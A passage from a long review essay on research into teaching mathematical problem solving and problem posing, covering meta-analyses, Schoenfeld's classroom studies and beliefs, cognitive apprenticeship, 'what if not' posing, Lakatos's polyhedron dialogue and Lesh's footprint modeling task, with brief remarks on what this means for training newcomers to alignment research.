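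Other critics say that a strategy is useless to someone who knows nothing about the subject. Carson (2007), in *A Problem With Problem Solving*, uses a textbook problem about seating 24 guests at square tables pushed together in a row. One table seats four people and each further table adds two, so *t* tables seat 2*t* + 2 and the party needs 11. The textbook solution has students draw the tables, make a chart and look for a pattern. Carson objects that a student with little mathematics won't recognize the pattern, and that one who can write down the formula doesn't need the chart. This objection leaves out the students in between, who are the ones teachers of problem solving are mostly concerned with. Carson also doubts that Pólya thought strategies could work without content, and rightly, since Pólya wrote in *How to Solve It* that good ideas are hard to have with little knowledge of the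 subject and impossible with none.

### Trials and meta-analyses since 1990

Many studies have tested strategy teaching since 1990, but few tested it on problems in the sense used here. The largest collection is Ray Hembree's 1992 meta-analysis, which combined 487 studies. Foster reports that it found an overall effect size of 0.77, with benefits where teachers had training in heuristics. An effect size is the difference between the averages of two groups, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.77 means the average student in the better group outscores about 78% of the other group.

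That would be a large gain, but the vast majority of the studies used routine word problems, which are essentially exercises. Foster points out that psychologists often call this kind of work "problem solving." A later review by Hodgen and colleagues (2018) found nine meta-analyses on problem solving in school mathematics. Most of them were about broad teaching approaches such as inquiry, and where they covered strategies, the advice tended to be like "read the problem, highlight the key words, solve it and check." We can't tell from any of this whether students benefit from learning to examine special cases. The evidence for worked examples has the same ambiguity, since Sweller and Cooper's "problems" were also mostly exercises.

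More specific teaching has clearer support, at least for young children. *Mathematics Report Roundup* (Sparks, 2017) describes an analysis of 21 studies with more than 3,400 elementary students, which found that children did better with word problems when they learned to identify the underlying type of problem and write the matching equation. This can support both Sweller's case for stored patterns and Schoenfeld's case for teaching cues.

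The best recent estimate of how much it helps to teach students to regulate their own work comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of interventions based on metacognition and self-regulation* (Hitt, 2023), which combined 60 studies of school mathematics and found an average effect size of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.60). The average student who had the teaching would outscore about 68% of those who didn't. Programs that combined a structured approach to problems with questions for students to ask themselves worked better than the others, which is encouraging for methods like Schoenfeld's three questions. But results varied widely between studies, and dissertations reported smaller effects than journal articles. The tests also measured general mathematics achievement, and students can improve on such tests without getting better at unfamiliar problems.

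Some results are too large to take at face value. The Queen Rania Foundation's *Metacognition and self regulation* (2021) lists an effect of 3.88 for a 1992 study by Cardelle-Elawar, who taught metacognitive skills to students with low mathematical ability. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student would outscore all but about one in 20,000 students in the comparison group. A 2003 study of third graders by Fuchs and colleagues has an effect of 2.81. Effects this large may mean that the test closely matched what the trained students had practiced. Poor reporting is another problem. Schumacker and Beasley, in *The Use of Problem Solving Strategies in Teaching Mathematics*, report two studies in which students who learned strategies scored significantly higher. They say they assigned students at random, but they also call the design causal-comparative, a term for comparing groups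 that already exist.

More specific instructions don't always produce more transfer. In *Problem-Solving Instruction and Problem-Solving Transfer*, Phye (2001) taught strategies at four levels of specificity. The groups differed in how well they first learned but did about equally well on a later transfer task.

The experiments closest to the test Tricot and Sweller asked for are in *Using a general problem-solving strategy to promote transfer* (Youssef-Shalala, Ayres and colleagues, 2014), which Sweller co-wrote. Some school students were told to make as many moves as possible while they practiced. In geometry, this could mean working out every angle they can, whether or not the question asks for it. In two experiments, students who knew little geometry did better on transfer problems after practicing this way than after practicing conventionally. In a third, students who used the strategy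 did better on the problems least like the practice ones than students who had studied worked examples. None of these three experiments found a difference on problems similar to the practice ones. A fourth, in economics, found an advantage for the strategy on both types of problem.

Youssef-Shalala and colleagues concluded that the strategy of making every available move helps novices but not students who already know the subject. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that general strategies are of no use to teachers. It fits the concession better, since students may already have had the strategy and needed only to be told to use it. They may also have learned more geometry by exploring each diagram. The strategy is much cruder than most of Pólya's. On Langley's problem, it means filling in angles, which doesn't lead to a solution.

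### What the two sides disagree about

Sweller and Schoenfeld agree on more than the tone of the debate suggests. Both think telling students to consider a related problem achieves little. Sweller and colleagues write that people acquire skill through "a large number of specific mathematical problem-solving strategies," and Schoenfeld found nearly the same thing when he broke Pólya's strategies into more specific ones. By Tricot and Sweller's definition, a student who has learned to try *n* = 1, 2, 3, and to recognize the problems where this helps, has gained knowledge of a domain whose problems include a sum of fractions, the subsets of a set and the lines through 22 points. Whether to call that knowledge specific or general is mostly a matter of terminology, and Schoenfeld himself came to classify strategies as knowledge.

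Sweller and Schoenfeld disagree about how to teach novices. Sweller would have them study solutions, with practice on problems of the same type in between. Schoenfeld thinks they also need problems that aren't labeled by type, and someone to point out what the solutions have in common. In his 1979 experiment, both groups studied the same worked solutions, and the students who also learned the strategies by name improved more. This suggests that naming the strategies helps more than the examples alone, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. A larger trial of the same kind would be more useful than more argument.

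They also differ over what else there is to learn. A store of patterns can explain why the mathematician thought of good ideas, and perhaps how he recognized bad ones, but it doesn't as easily explain why the students who knew enough to solve a problem spent twenty minutes on something else. Hitt's results suggest that teaching can help with this failure, whatever its explanation.

The benefits of worked examples were narrow, which limits their use for teaching deconfusion. Studying how Cantor made sense of infinity is an efficient way to learn about infinity, but a new confusion is unlikely to have the same structure as an old one. Kirschner and colleagues also warn against assuming that beginners should learn a discipline by doing what its researchers do, because researchers already have the knowledge that makes their methods work. Newcomers to alignment may therefore need to learn a good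 deal of existing theory before they start on open questions.

A student who has the knowledge and a suitable tactic may still not get started. Foster suggests that some students never add a line to a diagram because they don't feel allowed to change what they were given.

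## Beliefs about problems and the classroom that forms them

A student who doesn't feel allowed to add a line to a diagram has a belief about what solvers may do. Beliefs are the last of Schoenfeld's four categories, and he began to study them because of a result that amazed him. He recalls in *Rethinking mathematics education* (2024) that he gave a simple construction problem to first-year college students who had all taken high school geometry. They guessed, drew the guess with straightedge and compass, and looked to see if it was right. Eventually, he had students prove the theorem that solved the problem just before he gave them the problem. Schoenfeld (1988), in *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results*, reports that in one series of interviews, nearly a third of the students then started with guesses that contradicted what they had just proved.

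Suppose a student has just proved that a circle touching two crossing lines must have its center on a bisector of an angle between them. If she then has to construct such a circle, she can use this result to help locate the center. If she looks elsewhere, she can hardly have forgotten the proof in a few minutes. Schoenfeld's explanation is that she doesn't expect proofs to help her find anything, because in class they have only confirmed what the teacher already knew.

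### How many buses?

A similar failure appeared on a much larger scale in the third National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tested a sample of 45,000 American students. The test asked 13-year-olds how many army buses are needed to carry 1,128 soldiers if each bus holds 36. Thirty-one buses carry 1,116 soldiers, which leaves 12 without a seat, so the answer is 32.

Seventy percent of the students did the division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer. Another 29% wrote that the number of buses was "31 remainder 12," and 18% wrote 31. So about two-thirds of the students who divided correctly gave an answer that made no sense or left soldiers behind.

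Schoenfeld thinks that after years of exercises with a story attached, students learn to ignore the story and just do the calculation. Some teachers encourage this by teaching "key words." For example, in "John has 8 apples and gives 5 to Mary. How many apples does John have left?", the word "left" means subtract. In interviews, some students said they circled the numbers and then read the problem backwards, since the key word is usually near the end. This often gives the right answer, so they have little reason to stop.

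The test answers don't show what the students were thinking, and some students may have given a quotient and remainder because their teachers always wanted one. But that would also reflect a belief about what school problems are for. A respected mathematics educator complained to Schoenfeld that the question was unfair because such problems weren't in the curriculum. Schoenfeld called this outrageous. The complaint supports his argument, since it rests on the assumption that students can only answer questions of a kind they have practiced.

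### A year in geometry classes

To find out where such beliefs come from, Schoenfeld and his assistants observed a tenth-grade geometry class in upstate New York at least once a week during the 1983–84 school year, and occasionally visited eleven other mathematics classes. The geometry class was good by the usual standards. The teacher treated the students with respect and humor, and the students were attentive and scored in the top 15% on the Regents exam, the state's uniform test.

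The exam strongly influenced how the teacher taught constructions. It gave 10 points out of 100 for reproducing one of a dozen required proofs, but only 2 for a required construction, which students had to draw accurately but didn't have to explain. The school taught constructions near the end of the year so that students wouldn't forget them before the exam. Students spent about 90% of the class time on this unit practicing with straightedge and compass. One day the teacher called six students to the board, remembered that he had only one compass, and sent five of them back to their seats. The six then took turns drawing for twenty minutes. They could instead have all sketched their constructions at once and discussed why they worked.

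A triangle's angle bisectors meet at the center of the circle that touches all three sides, and the perpendicular bisectors of its sides meet at the center of the circle through its corners. The teacher also had a trick for remembering which is which. He told the class to draw a triangle with three unequal sides, sketch the angle bisectors and look at where they meet. That point is obviously not equally far from the three corners, so the angle bisectors must give the inside circle. The class never discussed why they give that circle. Any point on an angle bisector is equally far from the two sides of that angle, so the point where the bisectors meet is equally far from all three sides. Students who learn only the trick come to judge a construction by whether it looks right, as the college students did.

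Proofs had to be in two columns, with numbered statements on the left and reasons on the right. In one recorded lesson, the class spent 37 minutes on students' work at the board, 22 of them on its form rather than its correctness. Schoenfeld also had recordings of students who solved a proof problem in two or three minutes, said something like "All right, now let's do it properly," and spent up to fifteen more minutes writing it out. They had come to believe that the form of an argument matters as much as its content.

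Students also learned how long a problem should take. In a typical week, the five homework assignments had 28, 45, 18, 27 and 30 questions. The unit test on constructions had 25 questions for a 54-minute period, or about two minutes and ten seconds each. The teacher advised students to know their constructions cold "so you don't spend a lot of time thinking about them." In a year, Schoenfeld saw no one in the dozen classes work on what he would call a problem.

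His questionnaire asked all twelve classes how long a typical homework problem should take a student who understands the material, and how long it is reasonable to work on a problem before knowing that it's impossible. The average answers were 2.2 minutes, from 221 students, and 11.7 minutes, from 227. The first figure is a fair description of their homework. The second is more worrying, because students who give up after 12 minutes will never solve a problem that takes them 20. The pair in Schoenfeld's recordings who started again after a long calculation had already been working for about that long. But the wording of the second question may have affected the answers, since it implies that a student can know at some point that a problem is impossible.

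Finally, students came to think that other people had made mathematics and that their own job was to memorize it. When a student got stuck on a construction he had already learned, the teacher asked him for step one, then step two, and so on. The teacher sincerely told the class to understand the material, but one reason he gave was that anyone who memorized blindly and forgot a step would be in trouble.

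### Did the teaching cause the beliefs?

On the questionnaire, students also tended to agree that school mathematics is mostly facts and procedures to memorize, with an average answer of 1.75 on a scale from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("not at all true"). Yet they also tended to agree that doing geometry proofs helped them understand mathematical thinking (1.99). Schoenfeld suspects that the second answer repeats what teachers say, because the students didn't act on it. If so, other answers may repeat what teachers say too, and students' behavior is better evidence of their beliefs than their answers are.

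Schoenfeld concludes that students' beliefs came directly from their lessons, and each belief does match something he saw in class. But all twelve classes were taught in much the same way and their students gave similar answers, so he couldn't compare them with students taught differently. The tenth graders had also studied mathematics for many years before he met them, and the geometry course may only have reinforced what they already believed.

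Comparisons between countries provide some evidence for Schoenfeld's account, although the countries differ in many other ways. In 1989 Stigler and Perry reported that Americans were much more likely than Japanese people to attribute success in mathematics to innate ability. Teachers in Japan and China set harder problems, some of which children probably couldn't solve in a single lesson, and people there believed that understanding comes gradually with effort. Schoenfeld admitted in 1992 that much of the research on beliefs was still at the level of "telling good stories."

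Schoenfeld does not blame the teacher, who did what the school system asked of him. Hugh Burkhardt summed up the effect of important exams as "What You Test Is What You Get." Schoenfeld writes that years later, experienced teachers told him they would try his training program for a year but would leave if their students' scores fell by even one point.

### Letting the class decide

Schoenfeld's own course had no state exam, and he used that freedom to change what students thought a problem was. He asked them what they thought was true and why, instead of telling them what to prove. The class might spend days or weeks on a problem that he could have solved in a ten-minute lecture. He kept his solution to himself and left the class to judge each argument on its merits. Students weren't used to this. In a passage that Herbel-Eisenmann and Wagner (2009) quote, he writes that they have "little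 idea, much less confidence" that they can judge whether mathematics is correct. Herbel-Eisenmann and Wagner add that teachers who want to develop this confidence can unknowingly undermine it.

One class looked for all the whole numbers that satisfy

*a*² + *b*² = *c*²

The students soon decided to ignore multiples of solutions they already had, such as 6, 8, 10, which is 3, 4, 5 doubled. They proved that *c* is always odd in the solutions that remain. Then they noticed that in every example they knew, such as 5, 12, 13 and 8, 15, 17, the two largest numbers differed by 1 or 2. They conjectured that this was always true, and that there were infinitely many solutions of each kind.

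Schoenfeld reports what they proved but not how. For a difference of 1, they could have put *c* = *b* + 1, which gives

*a*² = (*b* + 1)² − *b*² = 2*b* + 1

Any odd number *a* greater than 1 therefore gives a solution, with *b* = (*a*² − 1)/2. For example, *a* = 7 gives 7, 24, 25. A difference of 2 works in a similar way. If the difference is 3, then

*a*² = (*b* + 3)² − *b*² = 3(2*b* + 3)

so *a* is divisible by 3 and *a*² by 9. That makes 2*b* + 3 divisible by 3, and so *b* and *c* are as well. The solution is then a multiple of a smaller one, which the class had agreed to ignore.

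At this point a student asked whether they would have a publishable theorem if they could prove the rest. They would not, since 20, 21, 29 is a solution with a difference of 8, and mathematicians have long known a formula for all the solutions. But the class's results on differences of 1, 2 and 3 were new to Schoenfeld. The students spent a long time on one question and made their own conjectures about it, which the students in the geometry classes never did.

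Schoenfeld knew the formula, so he could let the class follow a false conjecture, knowing he could correct it later if they didn't. An instructor who sets an open question in alignment theory doesn't know the answer, and so can't be sure that anyone will correct a false conjecture.

### Learning as an apprentice

*Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1987) explains how courses like this might work by comparing them with learning a trade. Its main example is Jean Lave's study of a tailoring shop in West Africa. An apprentice watches the master do a task many times, then tries it with reminders and help, which the master gradually withdraws as the apprentice improves. Collins and colleagues call these three stages modelling, coaching and fading. Lave thinks the watching matters because it gives apprentices an idea of the whole task before they attempt it, which they can use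 to make sense of corrections.

Students can't watch a mathematician think the way an apprentice can watch a tailor sew, so the teacher has to think aloud. In one demonstration, Schoenfeld works on the problem about polynomials with reversed coefficients. He first tries the quadratic formula, finds the result suggestive but not useful, and eventually turns to polynomials that factor easily, which give him a conjecture. His first idea for a proof looks messy, so he restates the conjecture and starts again. Afterwards he goes back over the two decisive steps.

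He knows the answer to that problem in advance, so the wrong turns are partly a performance. But he also invites students to bring difficult problems to class and tries to solve one at the start of each session. Sometimes he gets badly stuck. This shows students, as a polished solution can't, that getting stuck is normal even for an expert and doesn't mean the problem is impossible.

When the whole class works on a problem, the students suggest approaches while Schoenfeld helps decide which to pursue and when to give one up. In small groups they make those decisions themselves, prompted by his three questions.

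Collins and colleagues offer apprenticeship as a suggestive model rather than an exact one. A tailor's apprentice does whatever work comes into the shop, whereas a teacher can choose tasks that get harder in a sensible order. But apprentices can see that their skill is worth something because people buy what they make, and a school has to find another way to make the work seem worthwhile. Collins and colleagues also accept that books and lectures are important ways to learn, particularly in subjects with many facts and concepts.

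### One expert teacher

Collins and colleagues chose Schoenfeld's course as one of three "success models," along with methods for teaching reading and writing. They picked cases that had already worked, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The evidence from writing is more direct. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave children cards with prompts such as "An example of this..." and later took the cards away. The trained children still reflected more while planning an essay than a comparison group did.

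Schoenfeld wrote in 2013 that his students developed much more productive beliefs about themselves and about mathematics, but gave no figures there. Schoenfeld (2014) describes the work as a decade of design experiments, in which he changed the course as he learned from it and revised his theory at the same time. These changes make it even harder to tell which parts of the course helped.

Arcavi, Kessel, Meira and Smith (1998) analyzed how the class develops into a community in *Research in Collegiate Mathematics Education*, and the same volume has two more articles on the course. Such detailed observation can give other teachers a much better idea of what Schoenfeld does, but it can't separate the method from the teacher, because all three articles describe his teaching. To find out how much the method contributes, researchers would have to train other instructors to use it and compare their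 students' beliefs and work with those of similar students in an ordinary course.

A few other teachers have run similar classes. Magdalene Lampert asked fifth graders for the last digit of 7⁵. One boy, Sam, was certain that it was 7, while others thought it was 1 or 9. Lampert told Sam that he must have a proof in mind and asked another student to defend the 1. The class argued until they had worked out that the last digits of the powers of 7 go 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat, so Sam was right. This shows that such a class doesn't depend on Schoenfeld or on Berkeley students, but Lampert was also a researcher teaching lessons she had designed. Thomas Cooney's 1985 study of a beginning teacher is less encouraging. The teacher said he believed in problem solving, but he thought of it mainly as a way to make lessons fun, and he went back to drill when he had to cover the syllabus.

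Even in Schoenfeld's class, the students didn't have to find the question themselves. They chose which patterns to pursue, but he had given them the equation.

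## When the problem is not given: teaching students to formulate problems and concepts

Schoenfeld let his class choose which patterns to pursue, but in his laboratory experiments he chose the problem and the goal, and gave people little time and little contact with anyone else. Outside the laboratory, he notes, problems usually come out of some activity and have a history, and the goal or the problem itself may change while people work on it.

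The constraints were reasonable, since Schoenfeld could compare solvers only if they worked on the same problem. But they also meant that nobody could fail by asking the wrong question. Even the pair who spent twenty minutes on a hopeless approach knew what they had to prove. His recordings show how people choose an approach, but little about problem formulation, which means deciding exactly what to solve and which concepts to state it in.

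Schoenfeld's later theory doesn't fill the gap, because it starts from people's goals. He also considers it a serious limitation that he has studied individuals at single points in time. Someone who has just solved a problem knows more and will approach the next one differently.

Lesh and colleagues make a related complaint about the whole field. They write that outside school, people may start dealing with a dilemma or a vague discomfort long before they know which question they are answering. Mathematics educators have studied part of this as problem posing, which covers exercises in which students create or reformulate problems.

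### Asking "what if not?"

In 1987 Jeremy Kilpatrick published a chapter on where good problems come from. Most students get their problems from the teacher or the textbook, but Kilpatrick thought that creating problems "ought to be part of every student's education," not only part of a research degree. He described several ways to make new problems from old ones, including analogy, generalization and denying some feature of what is given.

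Stephen Brown and Marion Walter turned the last of these into a method they called "what if not." In *The Art of Problem Posing* (1983), they recommend starting from a known theorem or problem and listing its attributes. The student then supposes one attribute is false, asks what might be true instead, and tries to answer the resulting question.

A theorem about quadrilaterals can show how this works. If *P*, *Q*, *R* and *S* are the midpoints of the sides *AB*, *BC*, *CD* and *DA* of any quadrilateral *ABCD*, then *PQRS* is a parallelogram. The proof starts by drawing the diagonal *AC*. The line joining the midpoints of two sides of a triangle is parallel to the third side and half as long, so *PQ* in triangle *ABC* and *SR* in triangle *ACD* are both parallel to *AC* and half its length.

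A student might list these attributes:

- The quadrilateral lies in a plane.
- The marked points are midpoints.
- The quadrilateral comes first, and the midpoints come from it.
- The figure has four sides.

What if the quadrilateral doesn't lie in a plane? Folding it along *AC* lifts *D* off the page, but the proof still works because it treats the two triangles separately. The midpoints of the sides therefore always form a flat parallelogram, even when the quadrilateral isn't flat, which few people would guess.

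What if the points aren't midpoints, but lie a third of the way along each side? This question is ambiguous. If the student goes around the figure and measures each third from the corner she has just passed, she gets a parallelogram only if *ABCD* is already one. But if she measures from *B* along both sides that meet there, and likewise from *D*, then *PQ* and *SR* are both parallel to *AC* and a third of its length, so *PQRS* is again a parallelogram. The theorem depends on cutting the two sides of each triangle in the same ratio, and midpoints are one way to do that.

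What if the midpoints come first? Given four points, the student has to find a quadrilateral that has them as midpoints. She can pick any point as *A*, go through *P* and the same distance beyond it to reach *B*, then do the same through *Q*, *R* and *S*. The figure closes if she ends up back at *A*. Treating the letters as coordinates, *B* is 2*P* − *A*, and after four steps she is at

*A* + 2(*Q* − *P* + *S* − *R*)

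If the four points form a parallelogram, the expression in brackets is zero and every starting point works. Otherwise none does. With a fifth point *T*, and so a five-sided figure, the last step takes her to

2(*P* − *Q* + *R* − *S* + *T*) − *A*

This equals *A* for exactly one choice of *A*, so any five points are the midpoints of exactly one such figure, although its sides may cross.

These are good questions, and finding them took little inspiration. But the method works only on attributes the student has noticed, and someone who always draws on paper may never list "lies in a plane." It also doesn't tell the student which questions are worth pursuing. She could just as easily ask about points a seventh of the way along and learn nothing further. *Unraveling the Mystery of the Origin of Mathematical Problems* (Contreras, 2007) recommends similar moves to future teachers: proving, reversing,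 specializing, generalizing and extending. Contreras found that a single problem could supply many others suitable for high school, which suggests that the starting problem matters as much as the moves.

### Can students learn to pose better problems?

The most thorough estimate comes from *Enhancing mathematical problem posing competence* (Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides, 2024), a meta-analysis of 26 studies that tried to improve problem posing by school students, future teachers or working teachers. After one extreme result was removed, the average effect size was 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90), which means the average person who had the teaching would outscore about 76% of those who didn't. The effect was 0.73 on the quality of the problems, 0.60 on their number and 0.79 on outcomes such as attitudes, but chance could explain these differences.

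The true effect is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as you would expect if small studies with poor results tend to go unpublished. When Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by adding nine hypothetical missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.51. They found too little evidence to attribute the pattern to publication bias, but they had included only peer-reviewed work and acknowledge that bias may still have affected the result. Some studies tested a single group before and after teaching, and these tended to show larger effects than studies with a control group and tests at both times.

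That last difference is 0.58 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues report it as "58%," but the figure is a regression coefficient, not a percentage. In the same analysis, school students gained 0.89 standard deviations more than future teachers and 0.96 more than working teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adults who have done well under conventional teaching may be less motivated to pose problems. These comparisons are fragile because the analysis estimates 11 coefficients from only 30 effect sizes.

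There is no standard test of whether one problem is better than another, and most researchers designed their own. The same team reviewed 39 studies, including the 26 above, in Zhang, Stylianides and Stylianides, *Approaches to Supporting and Measuring Mathematical Problem Posing*. The most common measure of quality was difficulty or complexity, which researchers often judged by counting the steps in a solution. Others looked at whether a problem was solvable, clearly worded, original or open to several solutions.

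Counting the steps in a problem's solution can be a misleading way to judge its quality. "Ann has 12 apples, buys 5 and eats 3. How many are left?" takes two steps, and adding more purchases makes it longer without requiring any more thought. A better problem is to find which positive whole numbers are sums of two or more consecutive positive whole numbers. The question is short, and the answer is every number except the powers of 2. A scheme that counts operations has no good way of showing that this problem is better.

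Sandra Crespo and Nathalie Sinclair tried to get closer to what mathematicians value. In 2008 they had future teachers pose problems and discuss which were good, then introduced criteria such as surprise, novelty, simplicity and fruitfulness. The future teachers, who had judged problems only by their use in teaching, began to consider their mathematical qualities as well. Crespo and Sinclair are wary of methods like "what if not," which produce new problems almost without effort but do nothing to ensure that the problems are good. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the strategies researchers have taught work by changing the elements of a given situation. Students who learn them may mainly get better at producing variations.

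### Does posing help with solving?

In a 1994 review of problem posing, Edward Silver pointed out that posing and solving are closely connected. People can pose problems before, during or after solving one, and Silver counted reformulating a given problem as posing. By that definition, Pólya's students posed a problem when they replaced the box with a rectangle, and Schoenfeld's did when they suggested easier versions of the square in the triangle. Studies of solving therefore include some formulation, but students formulate the new problem only to help solve one that somebody else has set.

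Practice in posing problems may help students solve them. *Effects of Engaging in Problem-Posing Interventions on Learners' Cognitive Mathematics Outcomes* (Ran, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 26 studies from 2002 to 2024. The average effect of the interventions on what students learned in mathematics was 0.53, and it was larger when students saw example problems and when they used technology. This is reasonably encouraging for teachers, but "cognitive outcomes" is a broad category, and the average doesn't isolate success on unfamiliar problems.

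A later trial by Zhang's team, reported in *Problem Posing and Solving in Mathematics Education*, measured posing and solving separately. One teacher in China taught five lessons, totaling 220 minutes, to 81 students aged 13 to 15 in two classes. The teacher explained what problem posing is, discussed what makes a problem good, taught strategies, showed examples and had students work together. Scores rose by 0.58 standard deviations in posing, 0.65 in creative thinking and 1.61 in solving.

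Oddly, students' solving improved almost three times as much as their posing after a course in posing. The trial had no control group, so the gains may include the effects of ordinary lessons, familiarity with the test, or extra effort the second time. The researchers had checked that the two tests were about equally difficult, which rules out a difference in difficulty as the explanation. They advise caution because of the small sample and the setting, and planned a larger evaluation with 20 teachers in England to prepare for a randomized trial. Without a comparison group, the 1.61 gain in solving is better treated as a reason to run that trial than as an estimate of posing's effect on solving.

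There is less evidence about whether learning to solve problems makes people better at posing them. In 1996 Silver and Jinfa Cai found that middle school students who solved problems well also tended to pose more problems, and more complex ones, but able students may simply do better at both. In another study from that year, *Posing Mathematical Problems*, teachers and future teachers posed problems about a situation before trying to solve one, and again during or after the attempt. They posed more problems beforehand, but the attempt also influenced the problems they posed later. Posing fewer problems may be a good sign if people have learned which ones are worth posing.

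Questions can also come up during an attempt without anyone requesting them. Barabé (2025), in *Towards the Notion of Collective Mathematical Problems*, describes a class of ten- and eleven-year-olds who had to say which of the numbers 46, 81, 70 and 106 are divisible by 2. A boy called Louis said that 46 is, because 4 and 6 both are. The class wondered whether his method was valid and how it could apply to 106. They split 106 into parts in various ways and asked whether a number must be divisible by 2 if its parts are. Then they noticed that halving an even number seemed to give an odd one. This is true of every even number in the task, since the halves are 23, 35 and 53. The class looked for other examples, found that some halves are even, and tried to work out when each happens. (The half is odd when the number is not a multiple of 4.)

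The original task was an exercise for many of these children, but it led to four questions that the class couldn't answer immediately. The case shows how a wrong or incomplete answer can give people something to ask about. Because Barabé treats the class as a whole as the solver, it doesn't show how many children were puzzled, or whether any would ask such questions alone.

### How counterexamples changed the polyhedron

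Most posing tasks keep the concepts fixed. A student who varies a theorem about quadrilaterals doesn't have to wonder what a quadrilateral is. The best-known account of mathematicians revising a concept is *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, which first appeared as a series of articles in 1963 and 1964. It is a dialogue in which a teacher and some remarkably clever pupils discuss a formula that Leonhard Euler found in the 1750s. If a polyhedron has *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* faces, then

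*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The teacher offers a proof based on one by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat on a table. This reduces *F* by one, so it remains to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
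3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or two edges, a corner and a face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The pupils then produce solids that don't fit the formula. These are some of them:

| Solid | *V* | *E* | *F* | *V* − *E* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
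| Two tetrahedra joined along one edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

One pupil, Delta, defends the formula by changing the definition of a polyhedron. When someone mentions the hollow cube, he says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. The joined tetrahedra are a single surface, so he adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge, which excludes them because four faces meet at the edge they share. The picture frame satisfies both conditions, so he has to add another to exclude it.

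Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It can rescue the formula from any counterexample, but the class learns nothing about why the formula fails for some shapes. Another pupil suggests limiting the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is safe but gives up too much, because many dented solids also fit the formula.

The teacher prefers to find the step in the proof that fails for each counterexample. Step 1 fails for the picture frame because, even if the frame were made of rubber and had a face removed, the hole through the middle would keep it from lying flat. Step 1 works for the small cube on the larger one, but step 2 fails. The top of the larger cube is a face shaped like a square ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't divide it into two faces. The class then adds both conditions to the theorem. The formula holds for polyhedra that can be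 stretched flat after losing a face, if any line across a face, from corner to corner, splits that face in two.

Nobody would have thought of classifying solids in this way before seeing the proof and the counterexamples. Lakatos calls such a concept proof-generated. Mathematicians eventually went further and stopped treating the picture frame as an exception. If the faces have no ring shapes and the surface has *g* holes through it, then

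*V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*

The frame has one hole, so *V* − *E* + *F* = 0. By this point the question has changed from whether the formula is true of all polyhedra to what property of a surface *V* − *E* + *F* measures.

Lakatos's dialogue is much closer to deconfusion than anything in the studies of problem posing. Euler's successors believed they knew what a polyhedron was until they tried to prove something about it. But the dialogue is a reconstruction. Lakatos compresses more than a century of work into one classroom, keeps the actual history mostly in the footnotes, and has the pupils say what he needs them to say. Since the counterexamples and proofs are real, the dialogue is good evidence that a concept can develop this way, but it is no evidence that a class would do it unprompted. In 2008 Sean Larsen and Michelle Zandieh used Lakatos's categories to describe how university students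 revised their conjectures in an abstract algebra course, so real students can behave somewhat like his pupils, at least with an instructor who has planned for it.

### The footprint problem

In his own research, Lesh studies tasks in which students have to revise how they interpret a situation. He and others, including Lyn English, call this approach a models and modeling perspective. A model here is a way of describing a situation, developed for a purpose, and in a modeling task students have to produce one that other people could reuse.

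In one such task, which Lesh and Guershon Harel described in 2003, students see a very large footprint and have to work out how tall the person who left it was. They also have to explain their method so that the police could use it on other footprints. Lesh and Harel followed a group of three seventh graders whose idea of the problem changed several times:

- At first they made only general remarks about how big the person must be.
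- One of them put his foot beside the print, marked the difference with his fingers, and moved that distance to the top of his head. This assumes that somebody whose foot is a few inches longer is the same few inches taller.
- Later they began to think in multiples, so that a person with a foot twice as long would be twice as tall.
- They then measured one another and looked for a pattern in the results.
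- By the end they had a rule that a person is about six times as tall as their footprint is long.

Switching from adding to multiplying changes the estimate a lot. Suppose a student is 60 inches tall with a 10-inch shoe, and the print is 15 inches long. Adding the 5-inch difference to the student's height gives 65 inches, while multiplying the print's length by six, the ratio of the student's height to shoe length, gives 90. Nobody had told the students to use proportions. They could find out that adding was wrong by measuring one another, and they had a reason to check because the method was supposed to work for strangers.

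Lesh, who doubts that rules for choosing strategies can work, says that advice like Pólya's is meant for students who are stuck and can't think of anything relevant. The students in the footprint task had relevant ideas from the beginning, but these were half-formed and needed changing. Lesh and colleagues compare revising such ideas to engineering, where a specification lets designers test each version and choose a better one without knowing in advance what the best would look like.

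A record of one group can't show how often this happens, or whether the three students would have approached the next problem any differently. The effects of a modeling lesson are also as hard to separate as those of the teaching experiments that Lesh criticizes. The designers of the task knew that it called for proportions. The students had to find the right concept, but it already existed in mathematics, and their teacher could have explained it.

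### How much this resembles research

Problem-posing tasks in schools typically give students a picture, a story or an equation and ask for as many problems as possible, or for an easy, a moderate and a difficult one. A student can pose another problem in a minute, but a researcher who chooses a question may spend a year on it, so most of the researcher's skill lies in rejecting questions. Studies that score students on how many problems they pose reward nearly the opposite. Several studies also require that the problems be solvable, which is sensible for a teacher preparing a lesson, but a researcher often can't know in advance whether a problem is solvable.

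Time is another difference. In nine of the 26 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, the teaching took less than a day. *Problem Solving in Mathematics Education* (Liljedahl, Santos-Trigo and colleagues, 2016) retells the mathematician Henri Poincaré's story of putting his work aside to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had been using to define a new class of functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had found different concepts for stating his problem after working for a long time with the old ones. A short course can't reproduce that long period of work, but it could give students the habit of asking what else their problem might be about.

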